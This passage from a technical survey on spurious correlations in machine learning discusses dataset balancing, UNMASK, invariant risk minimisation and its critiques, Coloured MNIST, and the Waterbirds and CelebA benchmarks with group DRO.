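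An invariance test works for the "!!" but not for overlap, because changing the shared words often changes the correct label. Researchers instead collect pairs with high overlap but different labels, and the results depend heavily on which pairs they choose. On HANS, a test set in which the second sentence reuses words from the first, RoBERTa-large correctly classified 99.9% of the entailments but only 56.2% of the other pairs. On high-overlap pairs from MNLI itself, the figures were 97.1% and 93.6%. HANS includes constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as certain passives, so some of the errors may come from difficulty with the passive rather than reliance on overlap.

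They also studied *balancing*, or adding or removing examples until a feature no longer predicts the label. They trained one model only on high-overlap pairs and another only on low-overlap pairs, with equal numbers of each label. The model trained on high-overlap pairs did poorly on low-overlap ones, especially entailments, even though overlap could not have predicted the label in its training data. When they repeated the experiment with "!!" instead of overlap, accuracy barely depended on the group.

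Their explanation is that the two sets of pairs require different knowledge. High-overlap pairs may only require knowing that "the whole week" means "the entire week", while low-overlap pairs may require knowing that northern Canada is cold. This is plausible, but it also means that the experiment changed more than overlap. The experiment shows that balancing one feature isn't enough for a model to learn the combinations it has rarely seen.

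Researchers can also delete the feature from the model's internal representation of a text. After about 300 rounds of deletion, a simple classifier could no longer easily recover overlap from the representation, but the model's accuracy on its hardest group of examples had also fallen sharply. Deleting punctuation had little effect on accuracy. We would expect this difference if the model depends on overlap to compute something else.

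The last set of results is more mixed than the paper suggests, because only some training methods made an irrelevant feature harder to recover. Joshi and colleagues scored how easily a simple classifier could recover each feature after different kinds of training, with higher scores meaning easier recovery. Balancing the data by discarding examples barely changed the score for overlap, from 3.5 to 3.6, but lowered the score for punctuation from 47.6 to 10.2. Two other methods, which reduce the influence of examples where the shortcut works, left the punctuation score at 42.9 and 48.5.

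A cleaner version of the comparison used sequences of ten numbers. In one task, the label was 1 if the first two numbers matched, and whether the sequence contained a 2 was irrelevant. In the other, a 2 reversed the label. As the researchers weakened the correlation between the 2 and the label, the presence of a 2 became harder to recover from the network in the first task but stayed easy to recover in the second, even when the correlation was zero. The second task has the same structure as "not" and "delicious" in the balanced grammar.

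In *Fighting Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via a Causal Learning Perspective*, Zhou and Zhu (2024) build necessity and sufficiency into training. They switch off one internal feature of a classifier at a time, see how its output changes, and retrain the last layer to favour features that score highly on both. They estimate the scores from the classifier's own output, so the scores measure what the classifier needs to give the training label, and a useful shortcut could score well too. The method partly compensates by giving more weight to groups of examples that the first version of the classifier got wrong.

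### How much balancing is enough

If single-word correlations are the problem, the obvious remedy is to balance every word. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that this removes too little, and that going further eventually removes everything. Their first example is a training set with four texts:

| Text | Label |
|---|---|
| very good | Positive |
| very bad | Negative |
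| not good | Negative |
| not bad | Positive |

Each word appears once with each label, so the set meets the condition of Gardner and colleagues. A model can still memorise that "very good" is positive, and it will then misclassify "not very good". The argument against relying on "amazing" was that context can reverse its meaning, which is also true of "very good". To be consistent, we would have to balance pairs of words too, and then longer phrases.

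Their second example is the XOR function, where the input is two bits and the label is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Neither bit alone predicts the label, but the pair determines it. If we also balance the pairs, by adding a copy of each input with the opposite label, nothing remains to learn. Likewise, if the longest text in a dataset has n words and we balance every combination of up to n words, the labels carry no information about the texts.

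This conclusion assumes that we can't add longer texts. With real language, we could balance "very good" by adding correctly labeled sentences such as "not very good". But each addition creates new and longer combinations, so the process has no natural end. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate amount of balancing removes all the spurious correlations while keeping enough to learn from.

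Builders often balance datasets by *adversarial filtering*, which discards the examples that a model solves easily. Stronger models then find subtler patterns in what is left. Schwartz and Stanovsky describe this as an arms race. Accuracy on HellaSWAG, a filtered test of common sense, rose from 47% at release to 93% later. If the filtering model could exploit every pattern, only examples with no usable signal would remain.

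Schwartz and Stanovsky also doubt that complete balance is desirable. A gift usually makes people happy, and an elephant is usually taller than a zebra. Both generalisations have exceptions, so a strict rule would count them as spurious. But texts leave so much unstated that readers depend on such defaults, and a model that never learned them would be worse at interpreting text. They still accept that removing some correlations can help models generalise.

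Editing existing texts is another way to balance them. Gardner and colleagues worked out that, under strong independence assumptions, this should work in practice only if edits change the label about half the time for each word. If every edit reverses the label, a word the editor leaves in place becomes associated with the opposite label in the edited texts. The data fit this reasoning. For a set of yes-or-no questions, where edits changed the label 43% of the time for the median word, almost all the artifacts disappeared in the edited versions. For film reviews, where every edit reversed the label, the edited versions had about as many artifacts as the originals. Gardner and colleagues warn that human editors can't really satisfy the independence assumptions, so the result is better used as a guideline than as a guarantee.

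### Keeping the correlation and the reliance apart

Recent work still uses a definition as broad as the one that Gardner and colleagues proposed. In *UNMASK*, a spurious correlation is any pair of a label y and an attribute a for which

P(Y = y | A = a) ≠ P(Y = y).

Taken literally, this makes every useful feature spurious. The method narrows the set, first by how it prompts GPT-4o. The researchers give the model training examples without labels and ask for patterns that are "not logically necessary for the classification". GPT-4o writes each pattern as a line of code so that a computer can check which texts contain it. On MNLI, this produced 625 candidates. The researchers then removed duplicates, tested the rest for correlation with a label on two separate parts of the data, and kept ten.

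The second step tests whether a trained classifier relies on each pattern. GPT-4o edits texts to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label, and another language model checks the label. The pattern counts as exploited if the classifier's probability for the associated label falls significantly, by an average of more than three percentage points. BERT exploited nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa exploited six, although both were trained on the same data.

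The tenth pattern was a word like "always" in the first sentence and a word like "never" in the second. It had the strongest correlation, with odds of contradiction about ten times as high when it was present, but the test didn't show that either model relied on it. *UNMASK* presents this as a case where a strong correlation didn't lead to reliance. However, the test had only 27 usable edits, and BERT's average drop was 7.4 points, close to the 7.9 points for ordinary negation, so the sample may have been too small to detect reliance. RoBERTa's results on three other patterns are better evidence for the same claim.

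On a set of film reviews, all ten patterns the method selected were lists of sentiment words. One consisted of "amazing", "astonishing" and "astonished", and 83% of the reviews that matched it were positive. Eight of the ten patterns had enough examples to test, and BERT exploited none of them. Removing these patterns changed its probabilities by an average of 0.67 points.

The result shows that BERT doesn't depend on those particular words, but it doesn't show that BERT ignores sentiment words. The edits had to preserve the label, so an editor who removed "amazing" would have had to keep the review positive, perhaps by writing "wonderful". When the researchers instead erased the directions in BERT's representation that corresponded to the eight patterns, its accuracy fell from 92.07% to 72.22%.

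The same point helps explain a disagreement about negation. *UNMASK* treats negation and overlap as logically independent of whether one sentence follows from another, while Joshi and colleagues call them necessary. They differ partly because they make different edits. Joshi and colleagues accept any replacement that fits the sentence, so "will not grow" might become "will also grow", which changes the label. *UNMASK* looks for a replacement that keeps the label, such as "will stay the same". A human reviewer found that 45 of 50 accepted edits to sentence pairs did keep it. The label seems to depend on the negative meaning, which "not" is only one way to express, so whether a word is necessary depends on which replacements we allow.

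### Counting water

In the ordinary version of Waterbirds, the background matches the bird in 95% of the training images, so a z-test would flag water. It would also flag webbed feet, or anything else that appears mostly on waterbirds. Gardner and colleagues limit their claim to language, where context can reverse a word's contribution. No background makes webbed feet a sign of a landbird, so their argument gives us no reason to distrust the feet, and we can't use the counts to distinguish the feet from the water.

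Necessity and sufficiency do separate core from spurious features when the feature being tested is a water background. A pasted bird, such as a duck, keeps its label on any background, so water is neither necessary nor sufficient for the label. The same is true of the word "Titanic" in a film review.

If researchers balanced the dataset by adding landbirds on water and waterbirds on land, the z-test would no longer flag the water, even though "waterbird" would still mean the same thing.

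## Asking whether the correlation holds across environments

Webbed feet and water both correlate with the label "waterbird", so counts from one dataset can't separate them, but counts from several datasets might. If one photographer mostly finds ducks on lakes and another often finds them in farmyards, water will predict the label well in the first collection and poorly in the second, while webbed feet will predict it well in both. This suggests that a feature is core if its relation to the label is the same in every environment, where an environment is one source of data for the task, such as a camera site or a hospital. This approach requires someone to choose the environments, but not to outline objects or edit photographs.

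### Ducks, food and birdwatchers

The criterion comes from research on finding causes. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, proposed looking for sets of variables that predict a target in the same way under different conditions. Suppose an ecologist wants to know what determines the number of ducks on a lake, and has daily records of the food in the water and the birdwatchers on the shore. Food attracts ducks, and ducks attract birdwatchers. At weekends, more birdwatchers come for the same number of ducks, so the rule for predicting ducks from birdwatchers changes, while the rule for predicting them from food stays the same.

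For each set S of variables, the method tests whether a single rule fits every environment:

Y = μ + Σ γₖXₖ + ε, summing over the variables in S.

Here Y is the target, μ is a constant, γₖ is the weight on variable Xₖ, and ε is noise. The noise must have the same distribution in every environment and be independent of the variables in S. Peters and colleagues prove that, in a linear causal model, the set of all direct causes of Y passes this test, provided that the changes between environments don't act on Y itself. Other sets may pass too, so the method keeps only the variables found in every passing set.

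This makes the method cautious. If the ecologist compares weekdays with weekends, food passes, but so does the empty set, because the number of ducks has the same distribution all week. The two sets have no variable in common, so the method identifies no cause. Adding a third environment, in which someone has planted extra food, rules out the empty set and leaves food as the answer. Peters and colleagues note that if all the environments are identical and the variables have a joint Gaussian distribution, every set can pass.

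Researchers can use the method without knowing what changed between environments, which is a large advantage outside the laboratory. But it is hard to apply to photographs, because the number of possible sets of variables doubles with each added variable. Twenty variables already give about a million sets, and a photograph has hundreds of thousands of pixels. Also, no single pixel is a plausible cause of the label.

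### Letting the model build its own features

Arjovsky and colleagues kept the idea of stability but let a model construct the features. In their worked example, the target Y has one cause, X₁, and one effect, X₂. X₁ has variance σ², Y is X₁ plus noise of the same variance, and X₂ is Y plus noise of variance 1. The environments differ in σ². The table shows the best linear rule for predicting Y in two environments.

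| Variables used | σ² = 10 | σ² = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 1.00 X₁ | 1.00 X₁ |
| X₂ | 0.95 X₂ | 0.98 X₂ |
| Both | 0.09 X₁ + 0.91 X₂ | 0.05 X₁ + 0.95 X₂ |

The rule that uses both variables has the smallest error in both environments, but only the rule that uses X₁ alone stays the same. If a new environment set X₂ to a million regardless of Y, that rule would still work and the others would be very wrong. Peters and colleagues' test would reject X₁ here because the noise in Y differs between environments. Arjovsky and colleagues require only the weaker condition that the best prediction be the same.

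Their method, *invariant risk minimisation* or IRM, splits a model into a *representation* Φ, which turns an input into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into a prediction. It chooses Φ and w to

minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(w ∘ Φ),

subject to the condition that, in every training environment e, no other classifier w̄ has a smaller Rᵉ(w̄ ∘ Φ).

Rᵉ is the average loss in environment e, and w ∘ Φ means applying Φ first and then w. With the usual losses, the condition means that the average label for a given value of Φ is the same in every environment where that value occurs. A representation that records pasture would violate the condition if 80% of green photographs showed cows in one country and 90% did in another. A representation that records nothing can satisfy it, so the objective also minimises the loss.

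Solving this exactly would require finding the best classifier in every environment for every representation that training tries. The practical version, IRMv1, lets Φ make the prediction itself and minimises

Σₑ [Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · ‖∇w Rᵉ(w · Φ)‖²], with the gradient taken at w = 1.

Now w is a single number that multiplies the model's output, and ∇w measures how quickly the loss changes as that number changes. If a model relies on pasture, its confidence will be too high in the country where pasture is a weaker sign and too low in the other. Scaling its output down would lower the loss in the first country and scaling it up would lower the loss in the second, so neither gradient is zero and the model is penalized. The constant λ sets the size of the penalty, and with λ = 0 the method is ordinary ERM.

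### Coloured MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRMv1 on a modified version of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They gave the digits 0 to 4 one label and 5 to 9 the other, then reversed each label with probability 25%, so the shape of a digit predicts its final label 75% of the time. They coloured each image red or green according to its final label, but swapped the colour for 20% of images in the first training environment and 10% in the second. In the test environment they swapped it for 90%, so the colour usually indicated the wrong label.

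| Model | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible rule using shape only | 75% | 75% |

The 25% label noise makes this a demanding test because it leaves shape a weaker predictor than colour in training. Shape matches the label 75% of the time, while colour matches it 85% of the time on average across the two training environments. Any procedure that ranks features by how well they predict the training labels would therefore rank colour first. IRM can favour shape because shape matches the label at the same rate in both environments, whereas colour matches it 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other.

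IRM's score should be discounted somewhat. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) point out that the original experiment chose IRM's training settings using accuracy in the test environment, but chose ERM's arbitrarily. In ordinary use, nobody has the reversed data to tune on. When Kamath and colleagues compared the two methods over random settings, IRM still had a clearly lower test loss than ERM. But the IRM network that did best on its own training objective had a higher test loss than a model that always outputs zero, which favors neither label.

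### Making colour core

Suppose we change Coloured MNIST so that colour matches the label 85% of the time in both training environments. Shape still matches it 75% of the time, and the pooled training data contain the same mixture of shapes, colours and labels as before. But the two environments now have the same distribution, so whatever classifier is best in one is also best in the other, and the condition in IRM's objective no longer excludes anything. Minimising the loss then means following the colour, and the resulting model would be right 10% of the time in the reversed test environment.

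We can also construct a case where the criterion rejects shape. Suppose colour matches the label 85% of the time in both environments, while shape matches it 70% of the time in one and 80% in the other, perhaps because one group of annotators was more careless. Colour is now the stable feature and shape the unstable one, even though the digits look the same and a person would still explain the label in terms of digits.

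A real difference between environments can therefore show that colour is unstable, but the lack of a difference doesn't show that colour is core. For environments built like Coloured MNIST, with shape equally reliable in all of them, Kamath and colleagues prove that any two distinct rates of colour agreement, however close, are enough to identify the invariant predictors if data is unlimited. In a finite sample, even shape will match the label at slightly different rates, such as 75.5% and 74.5%, and there may then be no useful predictor that satisfies the exact condition. When Kamath and colleagues introduced discrepancies of about this size, a strict version of the method learned to output zero for every image. IRMv1 can tolerate such discrepancies if λ is moderate, but Kamath and colleagues know of no principled way to choose λ.

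How researchers divide the data also matters. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) used a coloured MNIST with two colours for each label and tried two ways of splitting the training set into environments. IRM did no better than ERM with either split.

Features that nearly everyone would call core can also fail the stability test. Suppose 60% of waterbirds and 10% of landbirds have a long neck. At a site with equal numbers of both, 86% of long-necked birds are waterbirds. At a site where only a fifth of the birds are waterbirds, 60% are. The neck alone fails the test because the average label for a long-necked bird differs between the sites, even though the anatomy is the same. A complete view of the bird would pass if it left no doubt about the label. For partial evidence, the criterion works only if the label is equally common in every environment or someone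 corrects for the difference.

### Three critiques of the method

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyses a model that can have many unstable features, whereas Coloured MNIST has only one. In this model, the label influences *invariant* features in the same way in every environment and *environmental* features in ways that vary between environments. (The paper avoids the word "spurious" because a correlation that the label itself produces isn't spurious in the old statistical sense.) If the observations are a linear mixture of these features, IRM is guaranteed to find the right predictor only when there are more training environments than environmental features.

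Suppose, for example, that waterbird photographs score an average of 3 for water and 1 for reeds at one site, and 1 for water and 3 for reeds at a second. Landbird photographs have the negatives of these scores, and the noise is the same everywhere. Neither score is a stable sign of the bird type, but their sum averages 4 for waterbirds and −4 for landbirds at both sites. A model that uses the sum as well as the bird satisfies IRM's condition and has a lower loss than a model that uses the bird alone, so IRM selects it. A third site where both scores averaged 1 for waterbirds would show that the sum is not stable either, because it would average 2 there. Real photographs may have hundreds of such background features, but few datasets have that many sites.

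When the mixture isn't linear, more sites may not help much. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a model that uses only the invariant features when the background resembles one of the training environments, and all the features otherwise. It uses only the invariant features on almost all the training examples, so it looks invariant and its penalty is tiny. In a sufficiently different environment, it uses all the features on nearly every example and behaves like a model trained by ERM. If the correlations also reverse strongly enough, it gets about 97.5% of the examples wrong. This proves that the objective doesn't exclude such a model, which is a serious gap in the theory. It doesn't show that ordinary training would find one.

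Kamath and colleagues found a fault in the gradient penalty that appears even with a single unstable feature and unlimited data. They reduced Coloured MNIST to two bits, one for the digit and one for the colour. In their failure case, the digit matches the label 90% of the time, and the colour matches it 80% of the time in one training environment and 75% in the other. The table shows how strongly three models favour the digit's label, on a scale from −1 to 1, and their loss (half the squared error) when the colour matches the label only 10% of the time.

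| Model | Digit and colour agree | Digit and colour disagree | Loss after colour reverses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| IRM with the practical penalty at full strength | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

The practical version relies on colour even more than ERM does, because the penalty checks only whether scaling *all* the outputs up or down would help. The best outputs would be about 0.95 when the bits agree and 0.38 when they disagree in the first environment, and 0.93 and 0.50 in the second. The model's 0.96 is too high in both environments and its 0.29 is too low in both, but the two errors cancel in the gradient, so there is no penalty. Arjovsky and colleagues had left open whether a model could avoid the penalty without being invariant, and this example shows that it can. More training environments with similar rates of colour agreement would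 not help.

All three models always predict the digit's label, so they would have the same accuracy and differ only in confidence. When Kamath and colleagues trained networks on a version of this problem, IRMv1 and ERM did about equally well. IRMv1's disadvantage was clearer with an architecture that processed shape and colour separately.

The broadest experimental challenge came from Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who had both worked on IRM. Their paper, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), compared nine training methods, including IRM and ERM, on seven image datasets that each contain several environments. They trained 45,900 networks, hiding one environment at a time for testing, and concluded that carefully implemented ERM matched or beat the best methods available. On Office-Home, for example, ERM averaged 67.5% accuracy on the hidden environments, compared with 65.5% for the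 best earlier published result. Part of that gain may come from using a larger network than most earlier work did.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also argue that a method is incomplete unless it includes a way to choose its settings without looking at the test environment. This is fair, and the original IRM experiment didn't meet that standard. But their benchmark is a limited test of stability as a criterion. They note that in every dataset except Coloured MNIST, changing the environment changes what the images look like but probably not how they relate to their labels. Those datasets therefore provide little signal for a method that relies on changes in that relation.

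### What remains of IRM

Some later work narrows the claims for IRM instead of disputing the critiques. Kamath and colleagues cite an argument by Ahuja, Wang and others that IRM can beat ERM only if the training environments overlap substantially, with similar inputs occurring in several of them. If each environment is one photographer's pictures, and the photographers never shoot the same kind of scene, the method has nothing to compare. Ahuja, Wang and their coauthors also proposed relaxing IRM's exact condition to an approximate one, and worked out how much data the relaxed version needs.

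Other work changed the training procedure of invariant risk minimization (IRM). *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* treats the environments as players in a game and looks for an equilibrium between them. It reports accuracy similar to or better than IRM's, with much less variance. A better procedure can help find invariant predictors, but the choice of environments still determines which predictors count as invariant. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that several other alternatives to IRM, including one that penalises differences in loss between environments, have the same weaknesses.

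By 2026, methods of this kind had little visible influence on leading models. Bell and Wang write that such models rarely benefit from causal inference, probably because the problem is hard, the advantages are unproven and other methods keep working. They cite works from 2018 and 2021, so their claim is better evidence of a long-standing opinion than of recent test results. The underlying idea is still common, since generalisability was the most frequent of their four frames. Related methods are also still used in narrower settings where someone knows which correlation will change, as in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, which deals with texts from several known sources.

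### Which shifts count

Even a perfect method for finding stable correlations would need a list of environments in which they have to be stable, because we can always imagine data in which a correlation fails. Bell and Wang compare this to the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that no optimisation method is best when we average over all possible problems. A claim that a correlation holds in "every environment" therefore has to be limited to a particular set of environments.

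Arjovsky and colleagues require each environment to come from a *valid intervention*, though it can be hypothetical, such as a world where someone has switched off the Sun. An intervention is valid if it creates no causal loops, keeps the noise in the label within a finite range, and leaves the average label unchanged for given values of the label's direct causes. The last condition guarantees that a rule based on the direct causes will be stable, because it excludes any environment that would make the rule unstable. But to apply this condition, we have to know what the direct causes are, which is close to what we wanted to use the criterion to find out.

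This circularity isn't fatal. The method of Peters and colleagues requires an ecologist to know that weekends don't affect how food attracts ducks, and she may know that without knowing everything that attracts them. It is less clear how this applies to photographs. A bird's species causes its appearance, so its beak isn't a cause of its species. Arjovsky and colleagues suggest treating the label as something an annotator wrote after looking at the pixels, which makes the pixels a cause of the label. On that view, an environment with different annotators might not be valid, and water would be a cause of the label if annotators took it into account.

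In practice, people use whatever environments their data contain, and many datasets don't record any. The handwriting in MNIST, for example, came from different writers under different conditions, but its creators shuffled the data so that the training and test sets would be similar. Arjovsky and colleagues object that shuffling discards information about what is stable across writers.

Creating environments after the data has been collected is risky. Suppose someone splits bird photographs by whether website users tagged them "seabird". The tag depends partly on the label, so a long bill could correlate differently with "waterbird" in the two groups even if nothing about birds had changed. Arjovsky and colleagues warn that arbitrary splits can destroy the invariance the method is meant to find.

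Even a large number of environments doesn't guarantee that a pattern will continue. Kamath and colleagues construct a smoothly changing family of environments in which a predictor is invariant across infinitely many environments but not in others further along. They also prove that a stricter kind of smoothness prevents this, and that with some further conditions added, invariance across almost any two environments ensures invariance across the whole family. The training data can't confirm that real camera sites vary this smoothly.

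One practical response, which Bell and Wang mention, is to have parties with different interests, including developers and intended users, each define tests for a model. A hospital could then require a pneumonia detector to work with the hospital's own scanners, even if the developer hadn't thought of them. This would give more people a say in which environments are tested, though the selection would still depend on their judgment.

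### Do mechanisms change less than frequencies?

A more principled reply to the problem of scope is *sparse mechanism shift*, a principle Eisenstein describes that comes from work by Schölkopf and colleagues. It holds that complex causal systems usually consist of smaller independent parts, and that moving to a new setting changes only a few of them. If so, we can concentrate on distributions that change only a few parts, rather than worry equally about every possible distribution.

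For language, Eisenstein adds that frequencies vary more between settings than basic facts about words do, which is why "delicious" seems a safer sign of praise than "pizza". Likewise, cows will still have four legs even if a new photographer has different habits. This gives us a reason, even before we have seen other environments, to expect some correlations to last.

This seems right as a rule of thumb. It explains why a dataset with randomly assigned labels is a poor objection to calling webbed feet a core feature. Random labels change the relation between a bird and its name, which rarely happens on its own, while a change of photographer is common.

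The principle is harder to use as a definition. "Usually" and "a few" allow exceptions, and the part that changes may be the one that produces the labels. If two hospitals use different standards for diagnosing pneumonia, the relation between a lung and its label changes even though the scanners stay the same. Some non-causal correlations are also very stable, such as the one between tides and moonlight.

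To apply the principle, we also need to be able to tell mechanisms from frequencies already. For example, someone will expect where ducks live to vary if they think of it as a frequency, but not if they think of it as part of duck biology.

### A hundred lakes and a farmyard

In nature, water should be a fairly stable sign of a waterbird, regardless of who takes the photograph. Its stability will vary with the sites, and the papers on invariance don't measure it. If the environments were a hundred nature reserves with similar mixtures of birds and habitats, water might predict the label about equally well in all of them. Adding farmyards, zoos or museum collections would make the correlation differ between environments.

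Suppose we have only the reserves, and the relation is the same in each. Water then passes this test, though it failed when we asked whether it is part of the bird and whether swapping it changes the label. The bird's appearance also passes. The procedure of Peters and colleagues keeps only the features that all the passing sets share, so here it would identify neither the bird nor the water as a cause.

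IRM would choose the stable representation that predicts best. For a clear photograph, it would use only the bird, because the lake adds no information. In fog, the lake does add information, so an IRM model could use it as a birdwatcher would, although counterfactual invariance forbids using it. Once the training data includes the farmyards, IRM should discard the lake even for photographs from the reserves, where it is still predictive, unless the model has some other way to tell where a photograph was taken.

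## Group labels and worst-group accuracy in benchmarks

Comparing environments requires data from several known sources, and many datasets don't record where each example came from. Most researchers who test a method against spurious correlations instead use a benchmark whose author has named the spurious feature. The author records an attribute of every example, such as the background of a photograph, and combines it with the class label to form *groups*. Two classes and two backgrounds give four groups. A method's score is its *worst-group accuracy*, its lowest accuracy on any group.

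### Birds cut out and pasted

The best-known benchmark of this kind is Waterbirds, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) from an existing collection of bird photographs. They labelled a bird "waterbird" if its species was on their list of seabirds and waterfowl, such as albatrosses, puffins and mallards, and "landbird" otherwise. Kingfishers are therefore labelled landbirds, although they live by catching fish. The collection marks which pixels belong to each bird, and the researchers used these markings to cut out the birds and paste them onto photographs of oceans, lakes and forests.

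Because 95% of the training birds in each class have the matching background, the four groups are very unequal in size:

| | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1,057 | 56 |
| Landbirds | 184 | 3,498 |

In the test set, half of each class is on water and half on land, so the background carries no information about the label. The validation set, which researchers use to choose training settings, has the same balance. Sagawa and colleagues point out that this is unusual. In practice, validation images would normally come from the same skewed source as the training images, which would make tuning harder and noisier.

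Their other image benchmark uses CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs. The model has to decide whether a person's hair is blond or dark, and the named attribute is gender, which the dataset records as male or female. Of the 162,770 training images, only 1,387 show blond men. Unlike the Waterbirds images, these photographs are not composites, and the correlation is weaker. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, measured it using Cramér's V, a standard scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association), and found 0.31 for CelebA and 0.87 for Waterbirds.

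Average accuracy can hide a complete failure on a small group. The 56 waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the Waterbirds training images, so a model could get all of them wrong and still classify 98.8% of the images correctly. When Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 in the ordinary way, its average accuracy on Waterbirds was 97.3% (with the groups weighted as in training), but its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. On CelebA, the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%.

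### Minimising the worst group's loss

If we know the groups, we can train for the worst one directly. *Group distributionally robust optimisation*, or group DRO, replaces the average in ERM with a maximum. It searches for the model f that

minimises max over g of (1/n_g) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), summing over the examples in group g,

where n_g is the number of examples in the group. The loss on any mixture of the groups is an average of the group losses, so it can't exceed the largest of them. A model with a low maximum is therefore protected against every change in the proportions of the groups. In practice, training keeps a weight for each group and raises it while that group's loss is high.

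The formula alone may make no difference, because a large network can memorise its training set. Once the loss is close to zero on every training image, the average loss and the maximum group loss are both close to zero, and group DRO has nothing left to improve. On CelebA, with standard settings, ERM and group DRO both had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1%. Sagawa and colleagues then added a much stronger penalty on large weights, so that neither model could fit the training data perfectly. ERM now fit the other groups at the expense of the rare one, and its worst-group accuracy fell to 37.8%, while group DRO reached 86.7%.

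They also compared both methods with simple reweighting, which trains on each group equally often. The table shows the results after they tuned all three.

| Worst-group accuracy | ERM | Reweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MNLI, with negation words as the attribute | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Group DRO cost between 1.4 and 3.5 points of average accuracy, which is a modest price if the rare groups matter.

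None of this helps to decide which features are spurious. Sagawa and colleagues write that they formed the groups from prior knowledge of spurious correlations, and their algorithm takes the groups as given.

The attribute used to define the groups doesn't have to be exactly right, however. In a further CelebA experiment, the researchers withheld gender and gave the method five other attributes, including whether the person was wearing lipstick and whether they were smiling. Crossing these with hair colour produced 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy on the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when the method was given gender. Lipstick is a close stand-in for gender in these photographs, so the result shows that group DRO can work with an approximate label for a known spurious attribute, but not that it can find one nobody suspected.

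### Two labels behind each image

Tests like Waterbirds assume a particular account of how the data arise, which Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, write out. Each example has a *class label* y, which the model must predict, and a *bias label* b. The class label produces the core features x_c, and the bias label produces the spurious features x_s:

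p(x_c, x_s, y, b) = p(x_c | y) · p(x_s | b) · p(y, b).

In Waterbirds, y is the type of bird and b is the type of background. The two labels usually agree in the training data. In the test data they are independent, so p(y, b) = p(y) · p(b). The training and test data differ only in how often each bird appears with each background.

One assumption here is that the core features depend only on y, so a duck looks the same on a lake as in a forest. This is true when the same cut-out image of a duck is pasted onto different backgrounds, but not quite true of ducks photographed in the wild.

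A stronger assumption is that core features are "perfectly informative" about the label in training, while spurious features are only imperfectly informative. (Barsbey and colleagues also assume that core features are harder to learn.) If the bird always determines the label, a model can ignore the background without losing accuracy, so accuracy and robustness do not conflict. Any loss of accuracy must then come from imperfect training.

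The conflict returns when the bird is hard to see. Suppose waterbirds and landbirds are equally common, and a bird seen through fog has a 70% probability of being a landbird, judging by its appearance alone. The odds of a waterbird are then 3 to 7. If the background matches the bird 95% of the time, a lake multiplies those odds by 0.95/0.05 = 19, to about 8 to 1, so the best answer in training is "waterbird". In a balanced test, the lake gives no information about the bird, so the best answer is "landbird". The benchmark therefore favours "landbird", although a birdwatcher at a real lake would do better to answer "waterbird".

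Yang and colleagues use a different formula, and the assumption of perfect core features has an odd effect on it. They describe an input as core features plus attributes a, and rewrite the probability of a label as

p(y | x) = [p(x_c | y) / p(x_c)] · [p(a | y, x_c) / p(a | x_c)] · p(y).

Yang and colleagues say a spurious correlation exists when the middle factor is much larger than 1 in training but not in the test data. But if x_c determines y, knowing y adds nothing to knowing x_c, so the middle factor's numerator and denominator are equal for the correct label. By this definition, a dataset with perfect core features would contain no spurious correlation, even if every duck in it were on a lake. The definition fits the foggy photographs better than it fits Waterbirds, which Yang and colleagues nevertheless list as having a spurious correlation.

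The two-label model also treats y and b alike, so exchanging them, along with the features they produce, gives another model of the same form. b is the bias label because the author put y in the label column. Barsbey and colleagues' Double MNIST dataset is an unusually clear example. Each image contains two handwritten digits, which agree in 97.5% of the training images. The left digit is core and the brighter right digit is spurious, but we couldn't tell this from the digits themselves.

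The paper also calls gender the core feature in CelebA and hair colour the spurious one, the reverse of what Sagawa and colleagues chose. This may be a slip, but the generative model would fit either choice.

### Benchmarks that disagree

A benchmark can stipulate which feature is spurious and still be useful if success on it carries over to other problems. Yang and colleagues built SubpopBench to compare methods across 12 datasets of images, texts and medical records, and trained more than 10,000 models with 20 methods. They found consistent gains over ERM on datasets where the main problem was a spurious correlation or a shortage of examples from one class. They found little gain where some attributes were merely rare, and none where the test data contained attributes that were absent from training.

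Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, first used these published results to calculate how closely the methods' worst-group accuracies correlated between each pair of benchmarks. There was only a mild positive correlation between Waterbirds and CelebA. The correlation between Waterbirds and NICO++ was negative, so methods that did well on one tended to do badly on the other. NICO++ has photographs of 60 kinds of object in six contexts, such as grass, water and dim light. The best method on Waterbirds, *deep feature reweighting* (DFR), was second-worst on NICO++. DFR trains a network normally and then retrains its last layer on data with equal groups.

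The reversal depends on the setting. Bell and colleagues used results from the setting where methods had access to the attribute labels and Yang and colleagues selected models by test accuracy. When the attributes were hidden during both training and validation, DFR came first on both benchmarks, with 89.0% on Waterbirds and 38.0% on NICO++.

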